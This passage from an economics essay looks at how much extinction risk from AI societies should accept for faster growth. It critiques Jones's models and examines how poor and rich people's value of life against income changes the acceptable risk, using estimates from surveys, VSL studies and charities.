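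The 2024 version partly answers this, since technology now raises the danger directly. But the fall in risk still follows from the assumption that β is greater than α. If new technology creates dangers faster than people can pay to remove them, the model makes catastrophe unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set that case aside because growth policy couldn't affect survival in it, which isn't evidence that people can buy safety by consuming less. With AI, they might be able to if governments can ban the most dangerous systems and accept slower growth, but might not if anyone can cheaply build a lethal system that nobody knows how to make safe.

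Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that policy is good, and they accept that severe and lasting policy failures could reverse their conclusion about faster growth. A society rich enough to want safety still has to get its government to provide it, and the model does not include elections, lobbying or competition between countries.

### How much to spend on safety

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will arrive and estimates how much the United States should spend to make it less dangerous. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He uses this example to show that a society has already made a sacrifice on this scale, without claiming that 4% was the right amount. He also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk from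 AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

Jones's baseline uses a much lower risk, a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable half. The baseline sets γ to 2 and gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, he finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

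The best amount to spend falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if the planner also counts one future generation as large as today's population. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the rest it was nearly always zero, typically because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

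The 15.8% looks too high even on Jones's own assumptions. US GDP per person is about $85,000, so ten years of spending at that rate would cost each American about $134,000. Cutting the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million (own calculations). The discrepancy seems to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending as a share of a ten-year period. If both were in years, the first dollar spent in the baseline would bring only about 42 cents of benefits, and the best amount to spend would be zero. With an initial risk of 5%, the best amount would be about 8% of GDP a year (own calculations, keeping Jones's other baseline values).

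Jones's simpler calculation doesn't have this problem. It values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, he suggests that this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. By the same reasoning, spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years, a total of about $8,500 per American, would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.915% (own calculation).

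For the whole country, 1% of GDP is around $290 billion a year (own calculation). Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, though the total has surely grown since. It is unknown whether $290 billion a year would reduce the risk enough because, as Gan notes, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe.

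## Why the models give poor countries a higher acceptable risk

Jones devotes only a few sentences of *The A.I. Dilemma* to the idea that poor people, whose marginal utility is high, would accept more risk. The accompanying graph plots v(c), the value of a year of life, against consumption, but marks only the US average. Jones doesn't calculate an acceptable risk for any poor country. According to the SIEPR article, poorer nations could become more tolerant of AI's risks if AI greatly raises their living standards.

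Jones had already made a similar argument about countries that grow richer over time. In *Life and Growth*, he found that safety eventually takes priority over economic growth under many standard utility functions, including log utility. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025), which Jones co-wrote, uses the same formula to compare different countries and the same country over time. Under log utility, its estimates of v for the United States rise from slightly below 2 in 1820 to about 5 in 2019, when v was just under 2 in Ethiopia. With AI-driven growth of 10% a year, the break-even annual risk would be about 2% for the United States and just over 5% for Ethiopia (own calculation).

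### Acceptable risk at different levels of consumption

The break-even annual risk is g/v(c), so a person whose v is half as high can accept twice the risk. The table applies Jones's formula to poorer people (own calculations). It assumes that AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, everyone has the same utility function, and v is 6 for the average American at every γ. "Any" marks cases where the formula gives life a negative value, so no risk of death is too high.

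| Consumption per year | Share of US average | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 1 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $20,000 | 1/2 | 1.9% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| $8,000 | 1/5 | 2.3% | 6.3% | 25% | Any |
| $4,000 | 1/10 | 2.7% | 19% | Any | Any |
| $800 | 1/50 | 4.8% | Any | Any | Any |

Under log utility, the American and the person on $800 would both start using an AI with an annual extinction risk of 1%. They would disagree about any AI with an annual risk between 1.7% and 4.8%. At 2%, for example, the American would refuse, but the person on $800 would run the AI for 29 years, until their consumption reached about $14,700. They would accept a 44% chance of extinction over that period.

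They would also disagree about when to stop. At an annual extinction risk of 1%, both want to stop at the same level of consumption, which the American reaches after 40 years. The person on $800 starts so far behind that they would need 79 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 55% (own calculations).

The gap between rich and poor is narrower when society adopts the AI permanently and faces a single risk at the start. With Jones's growth and discount rates and log utility, the highest acceptable risk is 36% for the average American, 46% for someone on $4,000 and 56% for someone on $800. If γ is 2, it is 4.9% for the average American, 10% for someone on $20,000 and 27% for someone on $8,000 (own calculations).

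Under the formula, people who consume more than the US average accept less risk. Someone who consumes $1 million a year has a break-even annual risk of 1.1% under log utility and 0.06% if γ is 2 (own calculations). Yet in the SIEPR article, Jones worries that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If he is right, they must have unusual preferences, such as a lower γ, because wealth alone should make them more careful.

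### A larger gain or a smaller loss

A poor person can have a higher break-even risk because growth does them more good or because death costs them less. Writing out v(c) separates the two:

break-even annual risk = g × (u′(c) × c) / u(c)

The top of the fraction, u′(c) × c, measures the value of a percentage gain in consumption. The bottom, u(c), is the utility of a year of life. The next table compares each with its value for the average American (own calculations, same assumptions as before).

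| Person | γ | Worth of a 1% gain (American = 1) | Utility of a year of life (American = 1) | Break-even risk (American = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On $800 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| On $8,000 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.59 | 3.8 |
| On $20,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.83 | 2.4 |
| On $8,000 | 2 | 5 | 0.33 | 15 |

Under log utility, a 1% gain is worth the same to a person on $800 as to an American. The person on $800 accepts nearly three times the risk only because the formula gives a year of their life about a third as much utility. This is a much less attractive argument than the argument that a thousand dollars matters more to the poor. Anyone who thinks life is worth as much, in well-being, to a poor person as to an American can't use log utility to argue that poor countries should accept more risk.

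When γ is above 1, growth also benefits poor people more. For someone on $8,000 with a γ of 2, this larger benefit multiplies the acceptable risk by 5, and the lower utility of being alive multiplies it by another 3.

When γ is below 1, a percentage gain is worth less to the poor person, which lowers the risk they should accept. Given Jones's value of life for Americans, the two effects cancel if γ is 0.83, so the claim that poor people should accept more risk holds only if γ is higher. Most estimates are, but the average of 0.71 that Chetty inferred from how people respond to wages puts the claim in some doubt. At that value, the person on $800 would have a break-even risk of only 0.9%, about half the American's (own calculations).

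The split, unlike the break-even risk itself, involves comparing one person's well-being with another's, so it depends on everyone having the same utility curve.

### Where the formula breaks down

The constant ū, fitted to the average American, is too small to keep utility positive below some level of consumption. These are the points at which the value of a year of life reaches zero (own calculations from Jones's formula):

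| γ | Share of US average consumption | Dollars per year | Dollars per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | $99 | $0.27 |
| 1.26 | 2.7% | $1,076 | $2.95 |
| 1.5 | 6.3% | $2,500 | $6.85 |
| 2 | 14% | $5,700 | $15.70 |
| 3 | 28% | $11,100 | $30.40 |

For anyone below these lines, the formula implies that death is better than life and that any extinction risk is acceptable, even without growth. The value of life for the person on $800 falls below zero once γ is above about 1.2, so the problem isn't confined to high values of γ. With the 1.26 that Layard and colleagues estimated from life satisfaction, the income at which life has zero value is almost exactly $3 a day, the World Bank's extreme-poverty line.

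With a γ of 2, the formula fails for much of the world's population. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) used household surveys to measure consumption in 13 countries. In the early to mid-2000s, average consumption was about 5% of the US level in India and about 7% in both China and Indonesia. If consumption follows a lognormal distribution, these averages and the surveys' measures of inequality imply that at least 94% of people in each country consumed less than a seventh of the US average (own calculations). The three countries then had about 40% of the world's population. Most people in sub-Saharan Africa must have been below that threshold too, since average income there was 4.4% of the US level in 2007.

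With a γ of 3, about 86% of Brazilians, 62% of Mexicans and 1.7% of Americans would also have had consumption below the line (own calculations).

The shares are probably lower today, especially in China, where consumption per person grew by 4.2% a year in the 2010s, according to Adhami and colleagues. These comparisons already adjust for lower prices in poor countries. Converting incomes at market exchange rates would have put even more people below the lines. But the adjustments are imprecise. Jones and Klenow warn that differences in quality are hard to account for, particularly in education and health care (*Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"*, 2016).

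The results become implausible well before v reaches zero. Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that v shouldn't fall below 1, because people would give up a year's consumption to be alive to consume at all. If v is at least 1, the break-even annual risk can't be higher than the growth rate, here 10%. The 25% in the first table exceeds this limit because it comes from a v of 0.4, which means that someone on $8,000 a year would accept a 1% chance of losing a year of life for $32. With a γ of 2, v falls below 1 for everyone who consumes less than about $11,400 a year (own calculations). Rosen's point is weaker close to starvation, where a small loss of consumption could itself be fatal, but people on $8,000 a year are far from starvation.

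Taking a better future into account does only a little to solve the problem of negative utility. Jones and Klenow found that some of their assumptions gave negative utility to some people in the poorest countries, and replied that a life can contain bad years and still be worth living overall. In Jones's model of permanent adoption, ordinary growth of 2% a year makes later years better than the present one, which, if γ is 2, lowers the point at which a whole future has zero value from $5,700 to about $2,900. For the person on $800, the discounted total stays negative even with AI growth of 10% a year forever, so the formula would rank immediate extinction above a successful AI (own calculations).

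Log utility avoids negative values for almost everyone, but its results for the very poor are sensitive to the value of life in the United States. If the average American's v is 7.5 instead of 6, the break-even risk for the person on $800 falls from 4.8% to 2.8%. If it is 4.5, the risk rises to 17%. Over the same range of v, the American's own break-even risk varies only between 1.3% and 2.2% (own calculations). A 25% uncertainty in the American's v produces a sixfold range in the poor person's break-even risk because v changes by the same amount for both, and the poor person's v is much smaller to start with.

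Jones and Klenow's appendix, which also uses log utility, has a similar problem. It values a 40-year-old's remaining life at 170 years of consumption in the United States and 13 in Malawi. Part of the difference comes from shorter lives in Malawi, but a 40-year-old Malawian who expects to live more than another 13 years would still value each remaining year at less than a year's consumption, on average.

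A single fixed curve may also fail to describe one country over time. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) infer changes in Americans' lifetime utility from the growth of the VSL and from interest rates. They estimate that it may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while a fixed log or similar utility function implies roughly a doubling. One possible reason is that consumption measured in dollars can miss much of the benefit of new goods. The estimate depends heavily on the interest rate, and a rate four percentage points higher would imply that lifetime utility had fallen by more than half. But if consumption is a poor guide to how well off Americans were in 1940, it may also be a poor guide to how well off Ethiopians are today, since they have some of the technologies that Americans lacked then.

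### Repairing the formula

Economists who compare welfare across countries have found negative values before. Adhami and colleagues found that with a γ of 2, v would have been negative in 84 of their 101 countries in 1960, which they consider hard to reconcile with VSL estimates for poor countries. Economists can keep v positive in several ways, which lead to very different gaps between rich and poor.

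One approach is to set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, as Growiec and Prettner do. Suppose γ is 2 and the floor is $400 a year. For a person living on $800, v is 1, meaning a year of life is worth one year's consumption. For the average American, v rises to 99, or about $4 million per year of life (own calculation), compared with Jones's figure of $250,000. Once γ is fixed, the formula has only one constant left, so it can't match both a realistic floor and the value Americans put on their lives.

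Jones and Klenow instead add a fixed amount to everyone's consumption before calculating utility. When γ is 2, they add 20% of average US consumption, or $8,000 in Jones's figures. With v fitted to 6 for the average American, and leaving out the leisure term in their function, the result is

v(c) = 5c + 1

This never falls below 1, so it satisfies Rosen's limit. The person on $800 has a v of 1.1 and a break-even risk of 9.1%. But the result depends on the amount added. With a γ of 1.5, Jones and Klenow add only 5%, a round number that keeps expected lifetime utility positive in all their countries. With that γ and Jones's value of life, adding 5% would still leave the person on $800 with utility very slightly below zero (own calculations).

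Adhami and colleagues let γ rise with consumption. They set it to 2 × c^0.6, so it is 2 for the average American and falls towards zero for the very poor. They chose the exponent so that v would reach zero only at the lowest consumption in their data, which was Zimbabwe's in 1995, at about 1% of the 2006 US level. For someone at 2% of US consumption, v is about 0.6.

Both repairs undermine the original reason for expecting poor people to accept more risk. They keep γ at or near 2 for Americans but cut it to about 0.2 for the person on $800, who would then be almost indifferent between a steady income and a risky one with the same average. A 1% gain in consumption is worth about 0.6 times as much to that person as to the American in Jones and Klenow's function, and 0.4 times as much in the one with rising γ (own calculations). The poor person still accepts far more risk, but only because a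 year of their life has between 5% and 11% of the utility of a year of an American's life in the repaired functions.

A more radical fix is to assume that v is the same at every level of consumption, which removes the gap between rich and poor completely. If v is 6, this requires a γ of 0.83. Adhami and colleagues test this assumption too, and note that some economists consider it a reasonable reading of the evidence.

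| Assumption | v for the person on $800 | Break-even risk, person on $800 | Break-even risk, average American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility, no repair | 2.1 | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| γ = 2, zero utility at $400 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| γ = 2, fixed amount added to consumption | 1.1 | 9.1% | 1.7% |
| γ rises with consumption | 0.6 | 16% | 2.1% |
| Same v for everyone | 6.0 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

We calculated these figures assuming AI-driven growth of 10% a year. The row with rising γ uses the lower American v of 4.87 from *Population and Welfare*. Depending on the assumption, the poor person accepts the same risk as the American or about a hundred times as much.

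Work on life expectancy suggests a gap near the lower end of that range. *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality* (Becker, Philipson and Soares, 2005) converts longer lives into an equivalent rise in yearly income. Elías's lecture slides, *La Salud como Capital Humano*, reproduce the results for 1960 to 2000. Sub-Saharan Africans gained 5 years of life expectancy, worth $72 a year, or 4.6% of their income in 2000. North Americans gained 7 years, worth $2,804 a year, or 8.5% of their income. A 1% longer life was therefore worth about 0.4% of income in sub-Saharan Africa and 0.9% in North America, a twofold difference between regions whose incomes differed by a factor of 21 (own calculations). The comparison is rough, because the method discounts later years and the extra years came at different ages in the two regions. It also depends on the utility function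 Becker and colleagues chose, so it isn't independent evidence of how poor people value their lives.

The last option is to give each country its own constant ū, chosen to match how people there trade money against the risk of death. Adhami and colleagues say they would ideally have estimates of this tradeoff for many countries and years, but they rely on a formula because good estimates are scarce. If γ is 2 and the person on $800 had a measured v of 2, their ū would have to be 150, compared with the American's 7, and their break-even risk would be 5%.

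This works for small changes in consumption but not for large ones. If that person's consumption rose to the US average, their v would be 149, about 25 times what Americans' choices imply (own calculations). A constant fitted to a poor country can't describe the same country after it becomes rich, which is what AI growth is supposed to achieve. This doesn't matter for the decision whether to start using the AI, because the break-even risk is g divided by the measured v, and neither γ nor the shape of the utility curve affects it.

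## Evidence on how poor people value their lives against income

To compare how rich and poor people trade money against their own risk of death, economists usually use the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. If the elasticity is e, and rich and poor people have equally many years left to live, then

v(c) = v(1) × c^(e−1)

where v(1) is the average American's value of 6. If e is 1, a person with half the income has half the VSL. A year of life is then worth the same number of years' consumption to both, and both accept the same extinction risk in return for the same growth rate. If e is above 1, the VSL falls faster than income, so poorer people would give up a smaller share of their consumption for safety and would accept more risk. If e is below 1, they would accept less.

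The table applies this to the person on $800 a year (own calculations, with AI growth of 10% a year):

| Income elasticity of the VSL | v for the person on $800 | Break-even annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13 | 0.8% |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.6% |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 12% |

Raising the elasticity from 1.0 to 1.2 more than doubles the acceptable risk over a fiftyfold gap in consumption. Log utility implies an average elasticity of about 1.27 between $800 and $40,000. If v shouldn't fall below 1, as Rosen argues, the average elasticity over the same range can't exceed about 1.46 (own calculations).

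### Estimates from comparing countries

Officials in poor countries rarely have a local VSL study, so they usually take a figure from a rich country and scale it down with an assumed elasticity. In *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Robinson, Hammitt and O’Keeffe (2019) searched for studies from the 172 countries that had been low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years. They found 26 that met their criteria, from only 15 countries, none of which still counted as low-income. Seventeen of the studies used surveys, and nine compared wages in safer and more dangerous jobs.

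Robinson and colleagues divided the VSL in each study by the country's income per person. This ratio is about 160 for the United States. They discarded results with ratios below 20, because adults should value their lives at more than the income they can still expect to earn, and results with ratios far above the American one, which they thought implausible for a poorer country. For the 15 remaining estimates, the elasticity needed to get from the American VSL to each estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.6 and averaged 1.5, the figure they recommend for low- and middle-income countries. They also set a minimum VSL of 20 times income per person, which keeps v from falling below 1 for someone with 20 years left to live.

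Robinson and colleagues removed results with higher ratios of VSL to income than the United States, which is what an elasticity below 1 would produce in poorer countries. Their average therefore can't show that the elasticity is above 1. They also removed very low ratios, so it isn't clear whether 1.5 is too high or too low. They saw no clear relationship between the VSL and income across the remaining studies, and they advise analysts to repeat every calculation with a VSL of 100 and of 160 times income. For a country with an income of $1,000 per person, an elasticity of 1.5 gives a VSL of about $21,000, while the two multiples give $100,000 and $160,000.

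Other reviews arrive at lower elasticities. Robinson and colleagues discuss a statistical analysis of wage studies that recommends 1.0, after finding that the data could not rule it out. But of the 13 countries it covered outside the United States, only two, India and Pakistan, were poor. Masterman and Viscusi analysed surveys instead in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2018), and estimated an elasticity of about 1.0 for lower-income countries and 0.55 for affluent ones.

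Poor people can accept a different risk from Americans even if the elasticity is 1.0 in poor countries, because the comparison depends on the average elasticity over the whole range from $800 to $40,000, which includes fairly rich countries. According to Robinson and colleagues, Masterman and Viscusi recommend transferring values between countries with an elasticity of 0.85 where income is above about $8,800 per person and 1.0 below that. These elasticities give the person on $800 a v of 7.9 and a break-even annual risk of 1.3%, which is lower than the American's (own calculations).

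These elasticities could be too low. Researchers and journals tend to reject estimates that fall outside the range they expect, and they may judge results from poor countries by American ones. If so, some low estimates of the value of life in poor countries went unpublished.

### Choices and survey answers in three African countries

Real choices about risk avoid some of these problems. The international airport of Sierra Leone lies across an estuary from the capital, Freetown, and at the time of the research travellers could cross by ferry, water taxi, helicopter and, in some periods, hovercraft. León and Miguel (2016), in *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, interviewed 561 of them and worked out the death rate for each kind of transport from accident records:

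| Transport | Fare | Travel time | Deaths per 100,000 passenger trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | $2 | 100 minutes | 4.43 |
| Water taxi | $40 | 35 minutes | 2.55 |
| Helicopter | $70 to $80 | 12 minutes | 18.41 |

León and Miguel valued travel time at each person's hourly wage. Someone who earns $15 an hour and takes the ferry instead of the water taxi saves $38 in fares but loses 65 minutes, worth about $16. Accepting an extra risk of death of about 1.9 in 100,000 for a net saving of $22 implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) below roughly $1.2 million (own calculation). Using 1,793 trips and allowing for comfort, noise and crowding, León and Miguel estimated an average VSL of $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for non-African travellers.

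These African travellers were not poor. They earned about $62,000 a year on average, and the typical Sierra Leonean among them earned roughly 50 times the country's GDP per person. The results also provide little information about the elasticity. An earlier version, *Transportation Choices and the Value of Statistical Life* (León and Miguel, 2013), reported 1.77. In the final version, comparing individual travellers gives only 0.03 to 0.04, while comparing the two groups' averages gives about 1, since the Africans earned 37% less than the others and had a VSL 38% lower (own calculation).

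Both groups' values look low, at about nine years of earnings each (own calculation), compared with about 160 years of income per person for the American VSL. One likely reason is that many travellers misjudged the risks. Sixty percent thought the ferry was the safest option, although it had the second-worst record. The method treats travellers who took the ferry in that belief as if they were accepting danger to save money.

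For much poorer people, León and Miguel cite earlier research, co-written by Miguel, on how far rural Kenyans would walk for cleaner water. That research estimated the value of preventing a child's death from diarrhoea at under $1,000. Families walked further to reach springs protected against contamination, and the extra walking was worth about 32 working days a year to a household. If cleaner water reduces deaths in the same proportion as illness, parents were giving up 8,742 working days, or 35 years of work, for each child's life saved.

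The dollar value is low in large part because the researchers valued walking time at 9 cents a day, about 7% of the local farm wage. They inferred this figure from families' answers about money and walking. At the full wage of $1.26 a day, the value of a child's life would be about $11,000 instead of $769. That equals about 35 years of work, so for a child with perhaps 60 years ahead, v would still be only about 0.6, if a year's wages are roughly a year's consumption (own calculations).

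A survey in Ghana and Kenya gives a much higher answer. The research organisation IDinsight interviewed poor adults in four regions in 2019. Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,820 of the interviews in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*. Respondents consumed an average of $751 a year after adjustment for local prices, so they were about as poor as the person on $800.

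Interviewers described a new disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and asked how much respondents would pay, in instalments over those ten years, for a medicine or vaccine that cut the risk by 5 or 10 in 1,000. The average offer for the smaller cut was $393, which implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $79,000. The yearly payment would be about $39, or 5% of one person's consumption. Depending on the method, Redfern and colleagues valued a year of life at 3.9 to 5.3 times yearly consumption, not far below the American figure of 6. Their central VSL is more than double what an elasticity of 1.5 predicts for people this poor.

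The range of 3.9 to 5.3 for v may be somewhat too high. It implies that respondents, whose average age was 40, had only about 23 years left to live. National life expectancy includes deaths in childhood, so people who reach 40 usually have more years left than life expectancy minus 40. With 30 years left, v would be between 3 and 4 (own calculations). Redfern and colleagues think the range is too low, because their respondents were poorer than the average Kenyan or Ghanaian and probably die younger.

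### Why the estimates disagree

Kenyan parents in the IDinsight survey valued the life of a child under five at about $50,000 at market exchange rates, roughly 65 times the value from the water study (own calculation). Two groups of poor Kenyans can hardly differ that much in their preferences, so most of the gap must come from differences in the studies' methods.

Hypothetical questions are one cause. The water researchers also asked families what they would pay to keep their spring protected for a year. The average answer was $17.64, about six times the $2.96 implied by how far they walked. Families who first heard a higher price gave answers about twice as high as those who first heard a lower one. If the people in IDinsight's survey exaggerated by the same factor of six, their v would be about 0.8 instead of 4.6 (own calculation).

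But walking distances can also understate the value of life. Parents will walk further for cleaner water to save a child only if they know that their usual water might kill the child. Protecting a spring might cut a child's bouts of diarrhoea from five a year to four, which is hard to notice, and deaths are rarer still. Low spending on health can also reflect a shortage of cash. A mother might gladly give up 5% of her income for ten years to protect herself but be unable to borrow the price of a vaccine today. People who turned down AI would give up future growth rather than spend cash, so IDinsight's question about instalments is closer to the AI decision than a clinic purchase is.

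In every survey of this kind, some respondents misunderstand small probabilities. IDinsight trained respondents with pictures of lotteries, car crashes and deaths, but Redfern and colleagues still dropped 37% of them from the main estimates for misunderstanding the risks. Among the rest, people who first heard about the larger risk reduction offered only 48% more than people who first heard about one half the size. The VSL was therefore about $90,000 for the smaller reduction and $67,000 for the larger one. An annual extinction risk of 1% is 20 times the yearly reduction that $393 would have bought (own calculation). If the VSL kept falling as risks grew, poor people would accept more AI risk than the survey suggests. However, the pattern probably reflects confusion about probabilities more than a real preference.

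Most of this evidence fits a v between 1 and 5 for very poor people, which gives a break-even annual risk between 2% and 10%. The 2% figure is close to the American's 1.7% and comes from the only one of these studies that asked very poor people about their own risk of death.

### The rates that funders use

Charitable funders also need a v, because they choose between programmes that save lives and programmes that raise incomes. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, measures benefits in "CG dollars", each worth as much as one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Because it assumes log utility, a 1% income gain for one person for one year counts as CG$500 whether that person earns $50,000 or $800 (Coefficient Giving, *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI*, 2026).

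*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), the technical note to that post, values a year of healthy life at CG$100,000. That equals 200 gains of 1% in income, so v is 2. Coefficient Giving previously gave health half as much weight relative to income in poor countries, which implied a v of 1. For the person on $800, a v of 2 makes a year of life worth $1,600. This figure measures benefit, and Coefficient Giving looks for opportunities that cost much less than this. It recently set its bar for health programmes at about $100 per year of healthy life saved.

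GiveWell, a non-profit that recommends charities, assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year and 2.3 to preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to illness or disability. Doubling consumption raises its logarithm by 0.69, so a one-unit increase in the logarithm is worth 1.44, the figure GiveWell uses in its spreadsheets. Dividing 2.3 by 1.44 gives a v of 1.6. GiveWell values preventing a death separately, and the value depends on age. It rises from 84 for a newborn to a peak of 134 for a child between five and nine, then falls to 12 for someone over 80. If a child between five and nine has 60 years left, the value of 134 also implies a v of about 1.6 (own calculations).

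GiveWell based these rates partly on judgement and partly on the IDinsight survey, which it paid for. Respondents valued preventing deaths more highly, relative to consumption, than GiveWell's staff had. GiveWell combined the results with its other work and settled on 100 for preventing a death. But it has said it doesn't believe respondents' answers represent a true and credible set of preferences.

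The next table compares the main sources (own calculations, except for the survey's v, with v = 6 for the average American and AI growth of 10% a year):

| Source | v for a very poor person | Average elasticity implied | Break-even annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masterman and Viscusi, recommended elasticities | 7.9 | 0.93 | 1.3% |
| IDinsight survey, Redfern and colleagues | 3.9 to 5.3 | 1.03 to 1.11 | 1.9% to 2.6% |
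| Jones's formula with log utility | 2.1 | 1.27 | 4.8% |
| Coefficient Giving | 2 | 1.28 | 5% |
| GiveWell | 1.6 | 1.34 | 6.3% |
| Robinson and colleagues, without their floor | 0.85 | 1.5 | 12% |

Coefficient Giving's rate almost matches Jones's formula for someone on $800, but the two differ for richer people. The organisation values a healthy year equally for everyone, so v is 2 for an American as well. On that basis, rich and poor people would accept the same 5% annual risk.

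The choice of v also affects claims about the benefits of AI. Latham-Proença uses Coefficient Giving's rate to convert the income that developing countries would lose by adopting AI late into a number of lives. With the survey's central v of about 4.6, the same lost income would equal fewer than half as many lives (own calculation). Whether the value of a life should depend on what the person can afford to pay is a separate, ethical question.

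### From personal risk to extinction

All of these values of v come from risks that leave the rest of the community alive. Another part of the IDinsight survey is slightly more relevant to extinction, because it asked people to decide for others. Respondents imagined choosing for their community between a programme that saved more children under five and one that saved fewer but gave cash to poor households. On average, they valued one child's life as much as about 91 cash transfers of $1,000. The figure was 14.5 transfers in Kenya and 201 in Ghana, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

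Thirty-eight percent of respondents, including just over half of the Ghanaians, always chose saving a child's life over giving out cash, even when the cash would go to 10,000 households. Someone who applied that rule strictly to AI would reject any extinction risk, however fast the growth. Yet people in the same survey were willing to pay ordinary amounts to reduce their own risk, so at least some of them must follow a different rule when they decide for a community. A decision about AI combines the two cases, because the person deciding would share both the income and the danger.

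Respondents also valued young lives much more than old ones. When choosing whom to save, they valued someone aged 19 to 40 about a ninth as much as a child under five. The estimated value for people over 40 was negative, which shouldn't be taken literally. This preference for saving the young supports Growiec and Prettner's argument that people would give up more to prevent extinction than to protect only themselves.

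Surveys of public attitudes to AI don't measure how poor people value their lives against income. Someone who says that AI will do more good than harm may be thinking of a chatbot that helps with schoolwork, and may never have considered extinction. Even an answer about advanced AI combines what people expect to happen with how much danger they would tolerate. Two people who each have a v of 4.6 and expect AI to raise their income by 10% a year have the same break-even annual risk, 2.2% (own calculation). If one believes the risk is 0.1% a year and the other believes it is 5%, the first will welcome AI and the second will oppose it. Greater enthusiasm for AI in a poor country could therefore come from higher hopes for growth or less worry about catastrophe, rather than a greater willingness to risk death.

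A direct test would have to state both the income gain and the risk of death. Researchers could ask people whether they would accept AI that raised everyone's income by 10% a year but carried a 2% chance each year of killing everyone, including their children. By the estimates above, the average American should refuse and someone with a v of 4.6 should narrowly accept. The survey would also need training and comprehension checks like IDinsight's, since more than a third of IDinsight's respondents struggled with simpler questions about risk.

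## How a global planner would weigh poor countries' gains and lives

An AI that could end humanity would put everyone in the same danger, so countries couldn't each choose their own level of risk. Under log utility, the average American would refuse an AI that brought 10% annual growth and a 2% annual risk of extinction, but someone who consumes a tenth as much would accept it. A global planner settles the disagreement by adding up everyone's utility.

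### The planner's rule

Suppose another year of AI use raises person i's consumption by a fraction gᵢ, which can differ from person to person. As in Jones's model, that person gains gᵢ × u′(cᵢ) × cᵢ in utility and loses δ × u(cᵢ) from the extinction risk. The planner runs the AI if the gains, added up over everyone, are larger than the losses. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

global break-even annual risk = [sum of gᵢ × u′(cᵢ) × cᵢ] / [sum of u(cᵢ)]

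For a single person, this fraction is g/v(c), so the global figure is an average of individual break-even risks, weighted by each person's utility. A country's weight is its population times the utility of a typical resident, so it counts for more if it has more people or if its people have more to lose.

The planner accepts more risk than the rich country would alone exactly when g/v is higher, on average, in the poor countries than in the rich one, because an average lies between the highest and lowest of the values being averaged.

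In a hypothetical world of five people, one rich person consumes $40,000, the American average, and four poor people each consume a tenth of that. Under log utility, a 10% rise in consumption adds about 0.1 units of utility for anyone, so if everyone's consumption rises by 10%, the total gain is 0.5. A year of life is worth 6 units to the rich person and 3.7 to each poor person, or 20.8 in total. Dividing 0.5 by 20.8 gives a break-even risk of 2.4%. If the AI adds only 2% a year to the poor people's consumption but still adds 10% to the rich person's, the total gain falls to 0.18 and the break-even risk to 0.9% (own calculations).

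With a γ of 2, the example puts the four people at a fifth of US consumption, or $8,000, instead of a tenth. At a tenth, the formula would give each of them a utility of −3, so the total for all five would be −6 and the planner would welcome extinction even without any growth. At a fifth, a year of life has 2 units of utility, and a percentage gain is worth five times as much as it is to the rich person.

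These are own calculations, with v = 6 for the rich person, whose consumption grows at 10% a year except in the second row:

| Case | γ = 1, poor at 1/10 | γ = 2, poor at 1/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rich person alone | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Poor person alone, growing at 10% | 2.7% | 25% |
| Planner, poor grow at 10% | 2.4% | 15% |
| Planner, poor grow at 2% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Planner, poor get no growth | 0.5% | 0.7% |
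| Growth for the poor at which planner and rich person agree | 6.2% | 0.7% |

The 6.2% in the last row comes from comparing the two values of v. A year of life is worth 3.7 years of consumption to the poor person and 6 to the rich one, so the poor person needs 62% as much growth to accept the same risk. The planner accepts more risk than the rich country would if AI gives poor countries more growth than this, and less risk if it gives them less.

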